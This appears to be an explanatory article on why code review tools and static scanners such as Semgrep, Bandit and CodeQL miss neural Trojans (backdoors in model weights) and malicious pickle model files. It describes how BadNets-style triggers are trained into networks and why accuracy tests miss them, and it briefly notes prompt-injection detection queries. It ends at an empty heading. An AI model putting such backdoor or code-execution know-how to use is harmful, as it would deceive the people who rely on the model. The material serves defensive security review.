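# Code review tools for machine learning security and why they miss neural Trojans

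## What is there to review in a machine learning model?

A machine learning model is software that calculates an output, such as a label, from an input, such as a photograph. Programmers write the outline of the calculation, and a training procedure fills in the numbers, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Code review is the practice of reading program text to find mistakes and sabotage. It covers what the programmers wrote, but not obviously the weights, which largely determine the model's output for a given input.

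Security reviewers care about the weights because an attacker can hide behaviour in them. A neural Trojan, which many papers call a backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a pattern of pixels or a phrase. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes the trigger as a pattern that only the attacker knows; the model works normally on inputs without the trigger.

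### One image classifier, from training to use

A small network that classifies handwritten digits is enough to show all the parts of a model. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) uses one with 784 inputs, 300 intermediate units and 10 outputs. Each input takes the brightness of one pixel in a 28-by-28 image, and each output stands for one digit. The network's prediction is the digit with the highest output.

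Training starts from 60,000 labelled images. The training code passes them through the network, measures the error *E* between the outputs and the correct labels, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

*w* ← *w* − α∇*E*

Here ∇*E* is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The code repeats this update until the weights settle, then writes them to a file. Later a different program, perhaps on another company's computer, loads the file, runs the model on a scanned digit and acts on the answer.

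What the network computes fits on one line:

output = φ(*W*₂ φ(*W*₁ *x*))

The list *x* holds the 784 pixel values, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights, and φ is a fixed function that the network applies to each number. The sequence (multiply, apply φ, multiply, apply φ) is the computation graph, which is the list of mathematical operations a model performs and the order in which data passes through them. A programmer can write this graph in a few lines, but nobody typed the weights. *W*₁ has 784 × 300 = 235,200 entries and *W*₂ has 3,000, so even this toy model contains 238,200 weights.

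| Part | In the digit classifier | Program text or numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60,000 images with labels | Numbers, plus labels |
| Training code | The script that adjusts the weights | Program text |
| Libraries | Outside code for the arithmetic and for reading images | Program text, though often in compiled form |
| Saved file | What the training code writes to disk | Mostly numbers; some formats can also hold instructions |
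| Computation graph | Two multiplications, each followed by φ | Program text, or a description inside the saved file |
| Weights | 238,200 learned values | Numbers |
| Loading program | The application that opens the file and uses the answers | Program text |

A model's saved file may or may not include its computation graph. Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, a paper from the security company NCC Group, defines a model as a stored data structure, typically a single file, that contains the specifics of the algorithm and the trained parameters. How much of this the file contains depends on the library, and two popular ones differ. Keras can save the architecture, the weights, the training settings and even the state of an unfinished training run in one file. PyTorch has a format that stores only the parameters, and the loading program supplies the graph from its own source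 code. A reviewer who wants to read the graph must therefore open the saved file in the first case and the application's code in the second.

The libraries are program text, but there is a lot of it. According to Anley, a modern cloud application has many hundreds or even thousands of dependencies, since each library pulls in others. Machine learning libraries also tend to bring in code for reading images, sound, video and compressed files, and flaws in that code expose the application even if it never uses those features. The loading program can have ordinary flaws too. If it builds the name of the model file from user input, a user may be able to make it load a different file, which checks on the original model would not cover.

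Few reviewers have access to all seven parts. Wang and colleagues list three common situations in which outsiders can plant a Trojan, and the reviewer can examine different parts in each. An organisation that trains its own model on someone else's data has everything in the table, but it did not collect the examples. One that sends its data and chosen graph to a cloud service gets weights back but does not see the training code run. One that downloads a finished model may have only the saved file, the libraries and its own loading program. Wang and colleagues note that this last customer often has the least expertise.

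*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that AI blurs the traditional boundary between a system's code and its data. The usual engineering practices for tracking versions and reproducing a build suit the source code that defines a model's architecture. Tracking is more limited for the final weights, which exist only after training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). The guidance recommends applying secure practices as fully as possible and documenting which parts they do not cover. For most organisations, those parts would presumably include the weights.

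### Code review and source code scanning

In everyday use, "code review" can mean a colleague reading a change or a tool scanning it. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of the institute's Secure Software Development Framework, defines code review as a person looking directly at the code to find issues, and code analysis as tools finding them, either alone or together with a person. Both apply to "human-readable code", which in the draft includes source code, scripts and any other form of code that an organisation deems human-readable.

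A source code scanner, also called a static analyser, examines program text without running it and reports likely security flaws. Vendors sell commercial off-the-shelf scanners ready-made for general software. Such scanners are standard tools, and NIST (2021) included static code scanning, "to look for top bugs", among eleven recommended techniques for verifying software. In the newer draft's example of static analysis, a person also reviews and fixes what the tool reports.

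Those definitions fit the training code, the loading program, the source of the libraries and a graph written as text, but they are hard to apply to the weights. A reviewer could print all 238,200 numbers of the digit classifier and read every one, but no single number is a mistake in the way that a missing password check is. The draft recommends that expert reviewers check code for backdoors, meaning backdoors in the code itself. A reader who comes from the machine learning literature could easily think this covers backdoors in the weights too.

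### Two things called a "Trojan"

The same trouble affects "Trojan", which security writers use for two quite different things.

Malicious code in a model file consists of ordinary program instructions that run on, and target, the computer that loads the file. Anley's example is a small model that sorts iris flowers, saved with pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. Pickle files can run code when a program loads them. Loading a doctored version of Anley's file can give an attacker a remote command session on the machine, even if nobody uses the model. The attacker might then read training data, mine cryptocurrency on the machine or alter other models.

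A neural Trojan changes the model's answers. The best-known example is *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US traffic signs and to treat a small sticker as a trigger. They put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The attack runs no foreign instructions. The computer carries out the same multiplications as it would for a clean network, but with different weights, and any harm comes from what a car using the network does with the label.

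Anley describes both kinds, but calls a file with malicious code a "Trojanned model" and uses "backdoor attack" for the kind in which the model contains no malicious code but misbehaves when some feature is present. Researchers often call the second kind a Trojan. A product advertised as detecting "Trojans in models" could detect either kind, so a buyer should ask which. Here "neural Trojan" means the behaviour in the network, and "malicious code in a model file" means the instructions.

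The idea of a neural Trojan took shape in 2017, when Liu, Xie and Srivastava, at the University of Maryland, considered a system designer who buys a trained network from a vendor instead of training one. In their example, the network controls a door that opens for faces it recognises. A dishonest vendor trains it to identify a spy as somebody with legitimate access, so the door opens for the spy. They borrowed the name from hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that take effect only under rare conditions. They also assumed that the Trojan sits in the weights, which is important for code review. A vendor could instead put it in the network's layout or in extra circuitry, but they argued that existing methods for finding hardware Trojans would apply in those cases.

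BadNets, from New York University, appeared the same year and described a different way for an attacker to control the weights. In its scenario, a customer sends training data and a description of the network to an outside trainer, who sends back the weights. Gu and colleagues first consider the obvious design for an attacker, which is a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first. The customer would notice the extra network, because the customer chose the layout. The trainer can change only the values of the weights, so the recogniser for the trigger has to fit inside the network the customer asked for. Their experiments showed that it does. The clean traffic-sign network and the Trojaned one had the same computation graph, so a reviewer who compared the two graphs line by line would have found no difference. A third group, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), also published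 a technical report on the subject that year, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*; its first author is a different Liu.

### Why an accuracy test does not find the Trojan

The customer in these stories does check the goods. The usual check is to run the model on labelled examples that played no part in training and count the right answers. Gu and colleagues write the rule for accepting a model as

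A(*F*, *D*) ≥ *a**

where A is the accuracy of the model *F* on the held-out examples *D*, and *a** is the lowest accuracy the customer will take. An attacker has to satisfy this rule and also make the model give wrong answers when the trigger is present. The two aims conflict only if some of the test examples contain the trigger. Suppose that a fraction *q* of them do. The measured accuracy is then

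(1 − *q*) × (accuracy on clean inputs) + *q* × (accuracy on triggered inputs)

and when *q* is zero the second term vanishes, however bad the behaviour it describes. Even a few stray triggers would do little. If one test image in 500 carried the trigger and the model got every such image wrong, the score would fall by about 0.2 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues at Maryland measured a gap of that size. Their clean digit network classified 97.97% of 10,000 test images correctly, and ten Trojaned versions averaged 97.77%, a difference of about 20 images. The trigger, a digit 4 in a printed computer font, set off the Trojan 99.2% of the time, but the ordinary test never included it because the test images were all handwritten.

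In the BadNets digit experiments, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every clean image. BadNets reports results for 90 Trojaned networks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. Their error on clean images ranged from 0.05 percentage points below that of a baseline network without a Trojan to 0.17 above it. Another Trojaned network, which shifted every triggered digit up by one, had a slightly lower error on clean images than the baseline, 0.48% against 0.50%. Raising the accuracy required to pass review cannot expose this last network, because it meets any threshold that the baseline meets.

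In the traffic-sign experiment, the untampered network averaged 90.0% on clean images. The three networks trained to misread stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and mislabelled more than 90% of the stickered stop signs. The second of these, whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, got only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs right, against 88.3% for the untampered network. A report of accuracy by type of sign would have shown this large drop. But 76.3% looks suspicious only next to the 88.3%, and a customer who has outsourced the training has no untampered copy to compare. Liu and colleagues make the same point about bought networks in general, which come without a trusted reference like the "golden" chip that hardware testers can use. They add that neural networks make occasional mistakes anyway, so a wrong answer during testing is weak evidence of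 tampering.

More test data of the same sort would not change much, because ten times as many handwritten digits would still include no printed 4. The tester would have to include the trigger without knowing what it is. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are 256^784 possible images of this size, a number with almost 1,900 digits.

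## Which code review tools are made for machine learning, and why are there so few?

An accuracy test does not find a Trojan, so a reviewer might next look for a code review tool built for machine learning. Such tools were still little explored in 2020. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) describe interviews their Microsoft team held with 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields they call "security sensitive", such as healthcare, banking and cybersecurity. The team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

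The interviews were about adversarial machine learning, meaning attacks that make a model give wrong answers or leak information. Most organisations lacked the right tools to defend against these attacks, but the paper gives two counts, 25 of 28 in the introduction and 22 of 25 in the findings. The second count leaves out three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily, and it matches the paper's table of answers (22 no, 3 yes). The introduction may include those three among the organisations without tools, since 22 + 3 = 25, but the paper does not explain the difference. The shares are almost the same, at 89% and 88%. The choice of organisations probably matters more, because the team left out startups and most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe.

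Siva Kumar and colleagues briefly described how a static analyser for ordinary software turns source code into a tree, works out the order in which statements can run, and searches the result for breaches of coding rules. For attacks on machine learning, they could name three toolkits that test a model by running it, but they called ready-made static analysis "less explored". The most promising work they cited was Code2graph, a research project that maps which functions call which others in machine learning code.

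### Semgrep rules for machine learning libraries

Several scanners now have rules for machine learning code. The fullest set is probably from the security company Trail of Bits, which writes rules for the source code scanner Semgrep. Trail of Bits says Semgrep can search for patterns in more than 30 languages. The company's *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* introduced 11 rules for machine learning libraries in October 2022. Its staff had read the source code of many of these libraries and turned common mistakes into patterns, so that other developers would not have to study every library they use.

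Five of the 11 rules flag ways an attacker may be able to run code on the machine, mostly through pickle. One concerns a flaw in how pandas, a library for tables of data, can read XML files. The remaining five find bugs and inefficiencies.

The pickle rules are useful because the danger is easy to overlook. When several computers train a model together, PyTorch's `broadcast_object_list` function pickles a list of objects and sends it from one computer to the others. Searching the code for the word "pickle" would not find this call. PyTorch's documentation warns of the danger, but Trail of Bits considered the warning too easy to miss and wrote a rule that flags the function and three others like it.

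Another rule looks for a bug in training code that can occur without an attacker. Programs often vary their training images at random, such as by shifting them slightly, and use several worker processes to load the images in parallel. With some combinations of libraries, every worker starts from the same random state, so they all make the same changes. The rule looks for the random number generator from NumPy, a library for calculations on tables of numbers, inside the part of a PyTorch program that supplies training examples. As published in 2022, it matches only `np.random.randint`, so it would miss the same mistake made with another NumPy random function.

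By November 2024, Trail of Bits' public list, *semgrep-rules*, included 24 rules for Python, 23 of them for machine learning or data libraries. Sixteen of those 23 warn of possible code execution. The newer ones cover Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and the joblib files that scikit-learn users often save. The company's *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) was mainly for Ansible, Java, Kotlin and shell scripts, judging by its full title, but the machine learning rules do not look abandoned. In August 2026 Trail of Bits still offered the collection and described it as part of its "ongoing development efforts".

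### One rule, from pattern to finding

Suppose that the program which loads the digit classifier keeps its weights in a NumPy file and contains this line:

`weights = np.load("digits.npy", allow_pickle=True)`

The last setting permits NumPy to load pickled objects. A reviewer opens the project's folder and runs `semgrep --config "p/trailofbits"`, which applies the whole Trail of Bits collection. The rule that matters here is `pickles-in-numpy`, and these three lines do its work:

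```
pattern: numpy.load(..., allow_pickle=$VALUE)
metavariable: $VALUE
regex: (True|^\d*[1-9]\d*$)
```

Semgrep parses the program and compares every function call with the pattern. Parsing lets it recognise `np.load` as `numpy.load` when the program has imported NumPy as `np`. The three dots stand for any other arguments, here the file name. `$VALUE` captures whatever the programmer wrote after `allow_pickle=`, here `True`. Semgrep then tests the captured text against the last line, a regular expression (a formula for matching text) that accepts either `True` or a whole number other than zero, since Python treats any such number as true in this position.

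The text passes, so Semgrep reports a finding with the rule's severity, "ERROR", and the rule's message, which warns that functions relying on pickle can run arbitrary code. The message also suggests a safer file format or Fickling, the company's own tool for examining pickle files. Small changes to the line give different results:

| Call in the loading program | Result |
|---|---|
| `np.load("digits.npy", allow_pickle=True)` | Finding |
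| `np.load("digits.npy", allow_pickle=1)` | Finding |
| `np.load("digits.npy", allow_pickle=False)` | No finding |
| `np.load("digits.npy")` | No finding, though NumPy 1.16.0 and earlier would accept a pickle |

Semgrep never opens `digits.npy`, so it reports the same finding whether the file is harmless or malicious. The reviewer learns only that the program would run a malicious pickle if somebody supplied one.

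### Rules inside general scanners

PyCQA's *Bandit* is a free scanner for Python. It builds a syntax tree of each file and runs small tests, called plugins, on the parts of the tree. Bandit's *Test Plugins* documentation page lists 44 plugins, two of which are specific to machine learning.

Bandit's *B614* check flags unsafe uses of `torch.load`, PyTorch's function for opening a saved model. Its documentation recommends either adding `weights_only=True`, so that PyTorch loads only tables of numbers and rejects other Python objects, or using safetensors, a file format designed to load safely. In the documentation's example, Bandit gives an unsafe call medium severity and high confidence.

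The other, described in Bandit's *B615*, covers downloads from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. A program can request the latest version of a model, a labelled version such as "v1.0.0", or a commit, a permanent identifier for one exact version. B615 flags any request that does not specify a commit, because an attacker who took over the model's page could attach an existing label to different files. Specifying a commit guarantees that the program receives the same file each time, but it does not protect against a Trojan that was already in that file.

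Both plugins are fairly new. According to the release dates in piwheels' *bandit*, B614 came out in September 2024 and B615 in July 2025. Bandit's most recent release, 1.9.4, came out in February 2026. It includes a fix to B615, which had been raising false alarms when a program stored the commit in a variable (Anavi, 2026, *python3-bandit*).

A user called Chris-tpt reported that B614 flagged `torch.jit.load`, a function related to `torch.load` that has no `weights_only` setting. Rules like these can also be right for one software version and wrong for another. Chris-tpt pointed out that PyTorch 2.6 and later use `weights_only=True` by default, so a plain `torch.load` no longer needs a warning there. The NumPy rule makes the opposite mistake and passes a plain `np.load` even on an old version where the call is dangerous. To get both cases right, a scanner would have to know which version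 the program will run with, and the line of code does not contain that information. The security advisory OSV's *PyTorch* describes a way to run code through `torch.load` even with `weights_only=True`, so a program could follow Bandit's advice, pass the scan and still be vulnerable.

CodeQL, a scanner from GitHub, can follow data through a program instead of matching single calls. GitHub's *Deserialization of user-controlled data* documents a query, CodeQL's equivalent of a rule, that reports when data from a user reaches a function that can build arbitrary objects. Its example is a web program that passes part of an incoming request directly to `pickle.loads`, which is a better reason to worry than the mere presence of the function. But the digit classifier's program opens a file with a fixed name and takes no data from a user, so the query would presumably report nothing. The documentation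 names three formats, Pickle, Marshal and YAML, and no machine learning loader, although CodeQL's underlying descriptions of Python libraries could cover more.

GitHub has recently put more work into applications built on large language models. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) introduced an experimental Python query for prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a language model receives. In July, *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) extended the JavaScript and TypeScript checks to more functions that send text to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These queries examine the application around a model and would give the same result if the model's provider replaced it with a Trojaned one. They are also a tiny part of the product, which runs 491 security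 queries in its default configuration, according to *CodeQL 2.24.1* (2026).

Commercial scanners have begun to include similar rules. Xygeni's *Unsafe Cookie*, a documentation page whose title does not match its contents, describes a high-severity rule, `python.unsafe_ml_model_load`, that warns about `torch.load` on files an attacker may have altered. A buyer of an off-the-shelf scanner may therefore already have a rule with "ML model" in its name, but that rule checks only the call that opens the model.

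Data scientists often write training code in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with text and results, and a few tools scan them. NB Defense, from Protect AI, checks notebooks for passwords, personal data and libraries with known vulnerabilities. These checks are sensible, but they are not specific to machine learning.

| Tool or rule | What it reads | What it flags | Sign of maintenance | What it leaves out |
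|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep with the Trail of Bits rules | Python code, for the machine learning rules | Unsafe loading and some bugs in training code | On offer in August 2026 | The contents of the model file |
| Bandit B614 | Python code | Unsafe `torch.load` | Bandit release in February 2026 | Other libraries' loaders; the PyTorch version in use |
| Bandit B615 | Python code | Hugging Face downloads without a fixed commit | Fix in February 2026 | Whether the chosen version is safe |
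| CodeQL deserialisation query | Python code and the path data takes through it | User data that reaches Pickle, Marshal or YAML | CodeQL release in July 2026 | Machine learning loaders, which the documentation does not name |
| CodeQL prompt injection queries | Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code that uses a language model | Outside text that may reach a prompt | Extended in July 2026 | The language model |
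| Xygeni's loading rule | Python code | Unsafe `torch.load` | No date in the documentation | The contents of the model file |

Every rule about loading also depends on the program calling the dangerous function by name. Flair, a text-processing library, has a function that loads a language model. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* explains that this function calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=False` internally. A program that uses Flair calls only Flair's own function, which B614 would not match. The reviewer would have to scan Flair's source as well, or wait for somebody to write a rule about Flair. Anley counted hundreds of dependencies in a typical application, so scanning them all or writing rules for them would take a lot of work.

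### Is there no agreed list of mistakes?

Code review tools for machine learning are probably scarce because a scanner can search only for patterns that somebody has written down. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues found little secure-coding guidance for machine learning. Most toolkits offered some best practices, but TensorFlow was the only framework with consolidated guidance on traditional software attacks. They suggested publishing paired examples of secure and insecure code and creating a shared catalogue of attacks on models, preferably as an extension of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They admitted that concrete advice would be hard to give because the field kept changing.

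The rules that have appeared since then fit this explanation well. Most of them describe mistakes that already had an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software flaws. CodeQL's query and Xygeni's rule both come under CWE-502, the entry for loading untrusted objects. Bandit lists unsafe `torch.load` calls under CWE-94, code injection, but flags the same line of code. Semgrep's guidance includes the same advice about `weights_only=True`. Because unsafe loading was already a known mistake, a rule-writer needs only the name of the function that loads the model in the new library.

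The Semgrep registry has a rule that flags calls to Keras's `load_model`, because the function may run code from a pickled model or from a model file with a "lambda layer", a step of the network that can contain arbitrary code. Semgrep can find the call, but the reviewer must open the model file to learn whether it has such a layer.

Other attacks give rule-writers no function to flag. If somebody tampers with a few hundred of the 60,000 training images, the script that trains the digit classifier doesn't change. A better catalogue would help people discuss this attack and might remind them to check where their data came from, but a rule would still have no pattern in the script to match.

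### Does the work fall between two teams?

Perhaps neither security staff, who know about scanners, nor data scientists, who know about models, take on the job of building these tools. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who worked with machine learning in companies, mainly data scientists and data engineers. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it. Responsibility for defending models was unclear, and the machine learning and security teams had little contact with each other. One engineer called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Only one participant, who worked in the defence sector, had colleagues who identified as experts in both security and machine learning.

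Data scientists left security to specialists, and the Microsoft interviews showed that the specialists in turn relied on suppliers. Many security analysts assumed that libraries from companies like Google and Facebook had already passed security tests against attacks on models. One organisation that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle such attacks.

This is good evidence about why organisations do not use defences, but weaker evidence about why so few review tools exist. Trail of Bits and Bandit's volunteers could write their rules without waiting for a data science team and a security team to agree. The division between such teams could still discourage toolmakers indirectly, because a company where nobody is responsible for securing models is unlikely to buy a tool for it.

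### Is there too little demand?

In the 2020 study, the 22 organisations without the right tools were explicitly looking for guidance, but only six of all 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried mostly about phishing and ordinary malware, and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which single attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers were poisoning (tampering with the training data), six were model theft, and four were a backdoored model. (The answers across all categories add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) Nobody chose attacks on the machine learning supply chain or on software dependencies. Yet unsafe loading and unpinned downloads, the main subjects of today's rules, belong roughly to those two categories. Toolmakers seem to have written the rules they could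 write rather than the ones these organisations would have put first.

Mink and colleagues suggest why demand is weak. Their participants learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which almost never included adversarial machine learning. None had encountered the subject in a compliance course. Clients, who often set the requirements, were unlikely to know about it. Participants who looked into it found research papers that were hard to turn into working software, and they had no defences ready for production use. The shortage may sustain itself, because people do not ask for tools they have never seen and so companies do not build them.

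Neither study asked about source code scanners in particular. Mink and colleagues recruited participants on the freelancing site Upwork and warn against generalising from them. Both studies also predate Bandit's machine learning plugins and CodeQL's prompt injection queries, so they explain the shortage of a few years ago better than the present one. There is little newer evidence. The abstract of a conference talk, No Hat's *Be Not Afraid* (2025), claims that traditional security tools "often fall short" on machine learning systems, but includes no survey or measurement to support this.

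The existing rules cluster tightly around loading and downloading. The more likely reason is that other risks have no pattern to search for, which more money would not necessarily change. Low demand and divided responsibility may well have slowed work on all the rules, but they do not explain this clustering.

### Which parts of a model still lack tools?

Rules for checking programs that load models are no longer scarce. A Python team can check for unsafe `torch.load` calls for free with Bandit or Semgrep, and some commercial scanners include the check too. Finding out how often these tools are right, and whether AI reviewers do better, requires measurement.

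There are fewer tools to choose from for training code. General rules, such as those about passwords and shell commands, apply to training scripts as they do to any other program, but the rules specific to training mostly concern speed and correctness. Similarly, any scanner for the right language can read the libraries' source code, if the reviewer has the source and the time to sort through the findings.

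These tools rarely check the computation graph, even when it exists as program text. One Trail of Bits rule flags NumPy functions inside a PyTorch model because they can produce a malformed file when a programmer exports the model to ONNX, a common exchange format. None of the rules above checks whether the graph contains an operation that should not be there.

ModelScan and similar products check the saved model file for instructions, but they are model file scanners, not code review tools in the usual sense. That leaves the training data and the weights, which none of the source-level tools in the table reads.

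## How well do code analysers and AI reviewers find flaws in machine learning code?

The rules in Bandit and Semgrep cover a few well-known mistakes, but a buyer cannot tell from a list of rules how many real flaws a scanner catches. To measure that, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. They can then calculate a tool's recall, the share of real flaws it reports, and its false positive rate, the share of sound code it wrongly flags. The flaws in these tests are ordinary programming mistakes in the program text, so a good enough tool could in principle find them.

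### Five analysers and 410 known flaws

The most direct test looked at the libraries that machine learning programs are built on. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues collected 410 past fixes: 245 from TensorFlow, 60 from MXNet, 58 from PyTorch and 47 from Mlpack. They searched each project's history for security keywords, then read through the matches, about 5,000 changes, to remove irrelevant ones. About half of the flaws belong to four types: 86 integer overflows (a number too large for the space meant to hold it), 45 race conditions (operations that interfere with each other because of their timing), 43 memory leaks and 34 null pointer errors (use of an address that points to nothing).

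The five tools were free analysers for C and C++, the languages used for most of the heavy calculation in these libraries. Flawfinder and RATS search the code's text for the names of risky functions. Cppcheck, Facebook's Infer and the Clang static analyser first convert the code into a structured form, and Infer and Clang can also follow values from one function into another.

For each fix, the researchers ran the tools on the affected files as they were just before it. A warning became a candidate if it pointed to a line that the fix changed. Two of the researchers then compared each candidate's message with the actual flaw and discarded coincidental matches. They also checked warnings on other lines, in case the flagged code was connected to the fix.

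| Analyser | Warnings | Warnings that matched a known flaw | Files with a detected flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | 85 | 9 | 5 |
| RATS | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Cppcheck | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Infer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clang static analyser | 270 | 0 | 0 |

Flawfinder and RATS overlap on two of these files, so the tools found flaws in six different files. The paper's total is five unique flaws in its abstract but four in its main findings, and the abstract of an earlier version, *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023), gives six. Both abstracts wrongly convert their total to 0.01%; five out of 410 is about 1.2%. The paper also gives true positive rates of 4.95% for Flawfinder and 3.07% for RATS, which do not follow from five and three detections among 410 flaws. The warning counts are rough too, because another table lists 168 for RATS instead of 40. But whichever total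 of flaws found is used, the five tools together missed more than 98% of the flaws.

Even the few detections seem to overstate how well the tools did. In one case, TensorFlow's developers had fixed an overflow by raising the memory reserved for a thread from 2 to 8 megabytes. Flawfinder flagged the right line, but apparently for the wrong reason. The old line called `StrCat`, a function that joins pieces of text, and Flawfinder's warning was about joined text overflowing a buffer. The type of flaw in the warning matched the actual type exactly in only one of the eight pairings of tool and file.

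Of the 138 warnings from the first four tools, 125 (91%) did not match a known flaw. Some may have pointed to real flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so the true share of false alarms could be lower.

For comparison, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner in which analysers found between 20% and 53% of the flaws in 27 ordinary software projects. Machine learning libraries may well be harder to analyse, but the two studies used different flaws and different ways of counting, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide.

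### Why did the analysers miss so much?

The tools missed flaws partly because they did not recognise the libraries' own functions. Flawfinder and RATS have lists of more than 200 risky C and C++ functions, but Mlpack frees memory through its own functions, such as `CleanMemory()`. A tool that does not recognise this function cannot detect a missing call to it. Memory leaks were the third most common type of flaw in the collection, and the four tools that label their warnings by type reported none.

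Other flaws consist of a missing check, so there is no suspicious name to search for. One piece of TensorFlow code reads the second and third dimensions of a table of numbers. The programmer left the comments "assumes rank >= 2" and "assumes rank >= 3" (the rank is the number of dimensions), but wrote nothing to enforce them. If a user passes in a table with fewer dimensions, the program may read memory it should not. To catch this, an analyser would have to follow the table from the user's call to this line and establish that nothing checked it on the way. Flawfinder and RATS cannot do this because they do not follow data.

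Cppcheck can find some of these flaws, but it is less reliable when a function exits in an unusual way. When TensorFlow decodes a damaged PNG image, one of its error-checking macros (a shorthand that expands into longer code) can end the function before it frees its memory. To detect this leak, Cppcheck would need information about both the macro and the TensorFlow function that should have freed the memory.

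Another overflow comes from the computation graph. Each function in the graph holds links to other functions, so deleting one can set off a chain of deletions that exhausts the program's stack if the graph is deep enough. Cppcheck mainly checks for overflows where code reads an array by position or calls a risky function, and this code does neither.

Infer and Clang use stronger methods, so it is more surprising that they found none of the flaws. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues attribute this mostly to rules that cover only simple versions of each mistake. For instance, Clang can spot the use of a null pointer in straightforward cases, but not a TensorFlow function that doesn't check whether one of its arguments is null.

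These explanations all suggest possible improvements, such as adding the libraries' functions to the tools' lists or following data further. Every one of the 410 flaws had a fix in the code, so toolmakers could write rules to detect them, but a neural Trojan in the weights has no line of code for a rule to detect.

The result is also limited to five free analysers and the C and C++ code inside libraries, so it matters most to the people who maintain TensorFlow or PyTorch. None of the tools examined a user's Python training script, and the study did not include Bandit, Semgrep, CodeQL or any commercial scanner.

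### What do scanners find in Python projects?

To study training scripts, researchers have run scanners over large collections of code and counted the results, without a list of known flaws to compare them with. These counts can show which mistakes are common, but not how many the scanners missed.

In *Shifting Left for Machine Learning*, Bhuiyan, Prowell and colleagues studied 278 open-source projects that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples, as in the digit classifier). The projects came from GitHub, GitLab and a collection called ModelZoo, and contained 36,022 Python scripts. The researchers ran Bandit, read the flagged code to remove false alarms, and matched the remaining alerts to CWE types. A second person repeated the matching for 50 scripts and agreed with the first about 83% of the time.

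They counted 3,964 weaknesses of 22 types in 2,982 scripts, about one in 12 of those examined. The most common type, with 1,328 cases, was "use of potentially dangerous function", which includes loading pickle files. Command injection (letting outside text become part of a system command) came next with 551, followed by weak random numbers with 509.

These are better read as places to check than as proven flaws, because the researchers counted every dangerous function without asking whether the programmer had used it unsafely. They also counted each hard-coded password under two types, so 110 cases appear twice. Some of their examples are clearly harmless. Their example of a weak random number is a line that picks colours, which don't need to be unpredictable. Their example of a hard-coded password is a variable called `_TOKEN`, whose value is the marker that language models commonly use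 for an unknown word.

The same problem affects one of their recommendations. They advise reviewers who find command injection to look for dangerous functions too, because in all three collections more than half of the command injection cases were in scripts that also contained a dangerous function. But they count importing `subprocess`, Python's module for running other programs, as a dangerous function. A script that runs system commands will usually import it, so much of the overlap probably comes from Bandit flagging the same activity twice.

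About 24% of the weaknesses were in scripts related to training and 40% in those related to testing, with some in both. The researchers identified these scripts by searching for the words "train" and "test" and then checking the contents, so the testing group may include ordinary software tests as well as scripts that test a model.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, analysed a much larger collection called Meta Kaggle for Code. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, had released this dataset of its users' code. The team examined about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that users ran on the site between April 2020 and August 2023. It converted the notebooks to plain Python and scanned everything with 162 Semgrep rules from Semgrep's Python collection and Trail of Bits. It also used TruffleHog to search for passwords and access keys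 and test whether they still worked.

TruffleHog found more than 140 working credentials for services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. This is probably the most reliable number in the analysis, because a working credential is a security problem whatever the surrounding code does.

The most common risk was unsafe loading. The team found over 45,000 places where programs loaded pickle files through pandas, joblib or NumPy. One user's script opened every file in a folder with `np.load` and `allow_pickle=True`, the same call that a Trail of Bits rule flags in the digit classifier's loading program. ONNX, which the team considers a safer format, appeared in only nine direct imports, compared with almost 5,000 for pickle.

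But the team found no program that loaded such a file from a source an attacker could easily hijack, and Google's Safe Browsing service did not link any web address in the code to malware. NVIDIA cautions that many of the files are successive versions of the same work, that only some of the findings are likely to be exploitable, and that having more rules about loading produces more findings about loading. Competition code is also rougher than code that companies deploy, although a similar check of more than 300 highly ranked machine learning projects on GitHub found the same range of problems.

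Researchers have since studied the code that people publish with their models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) runs Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep on model repositories because each suits different kinds of flaw. Like the two earlier analyses, it starts from what the scanners report, so it doesn't count flaws that all three miss.

### Do language models make better reviewers?

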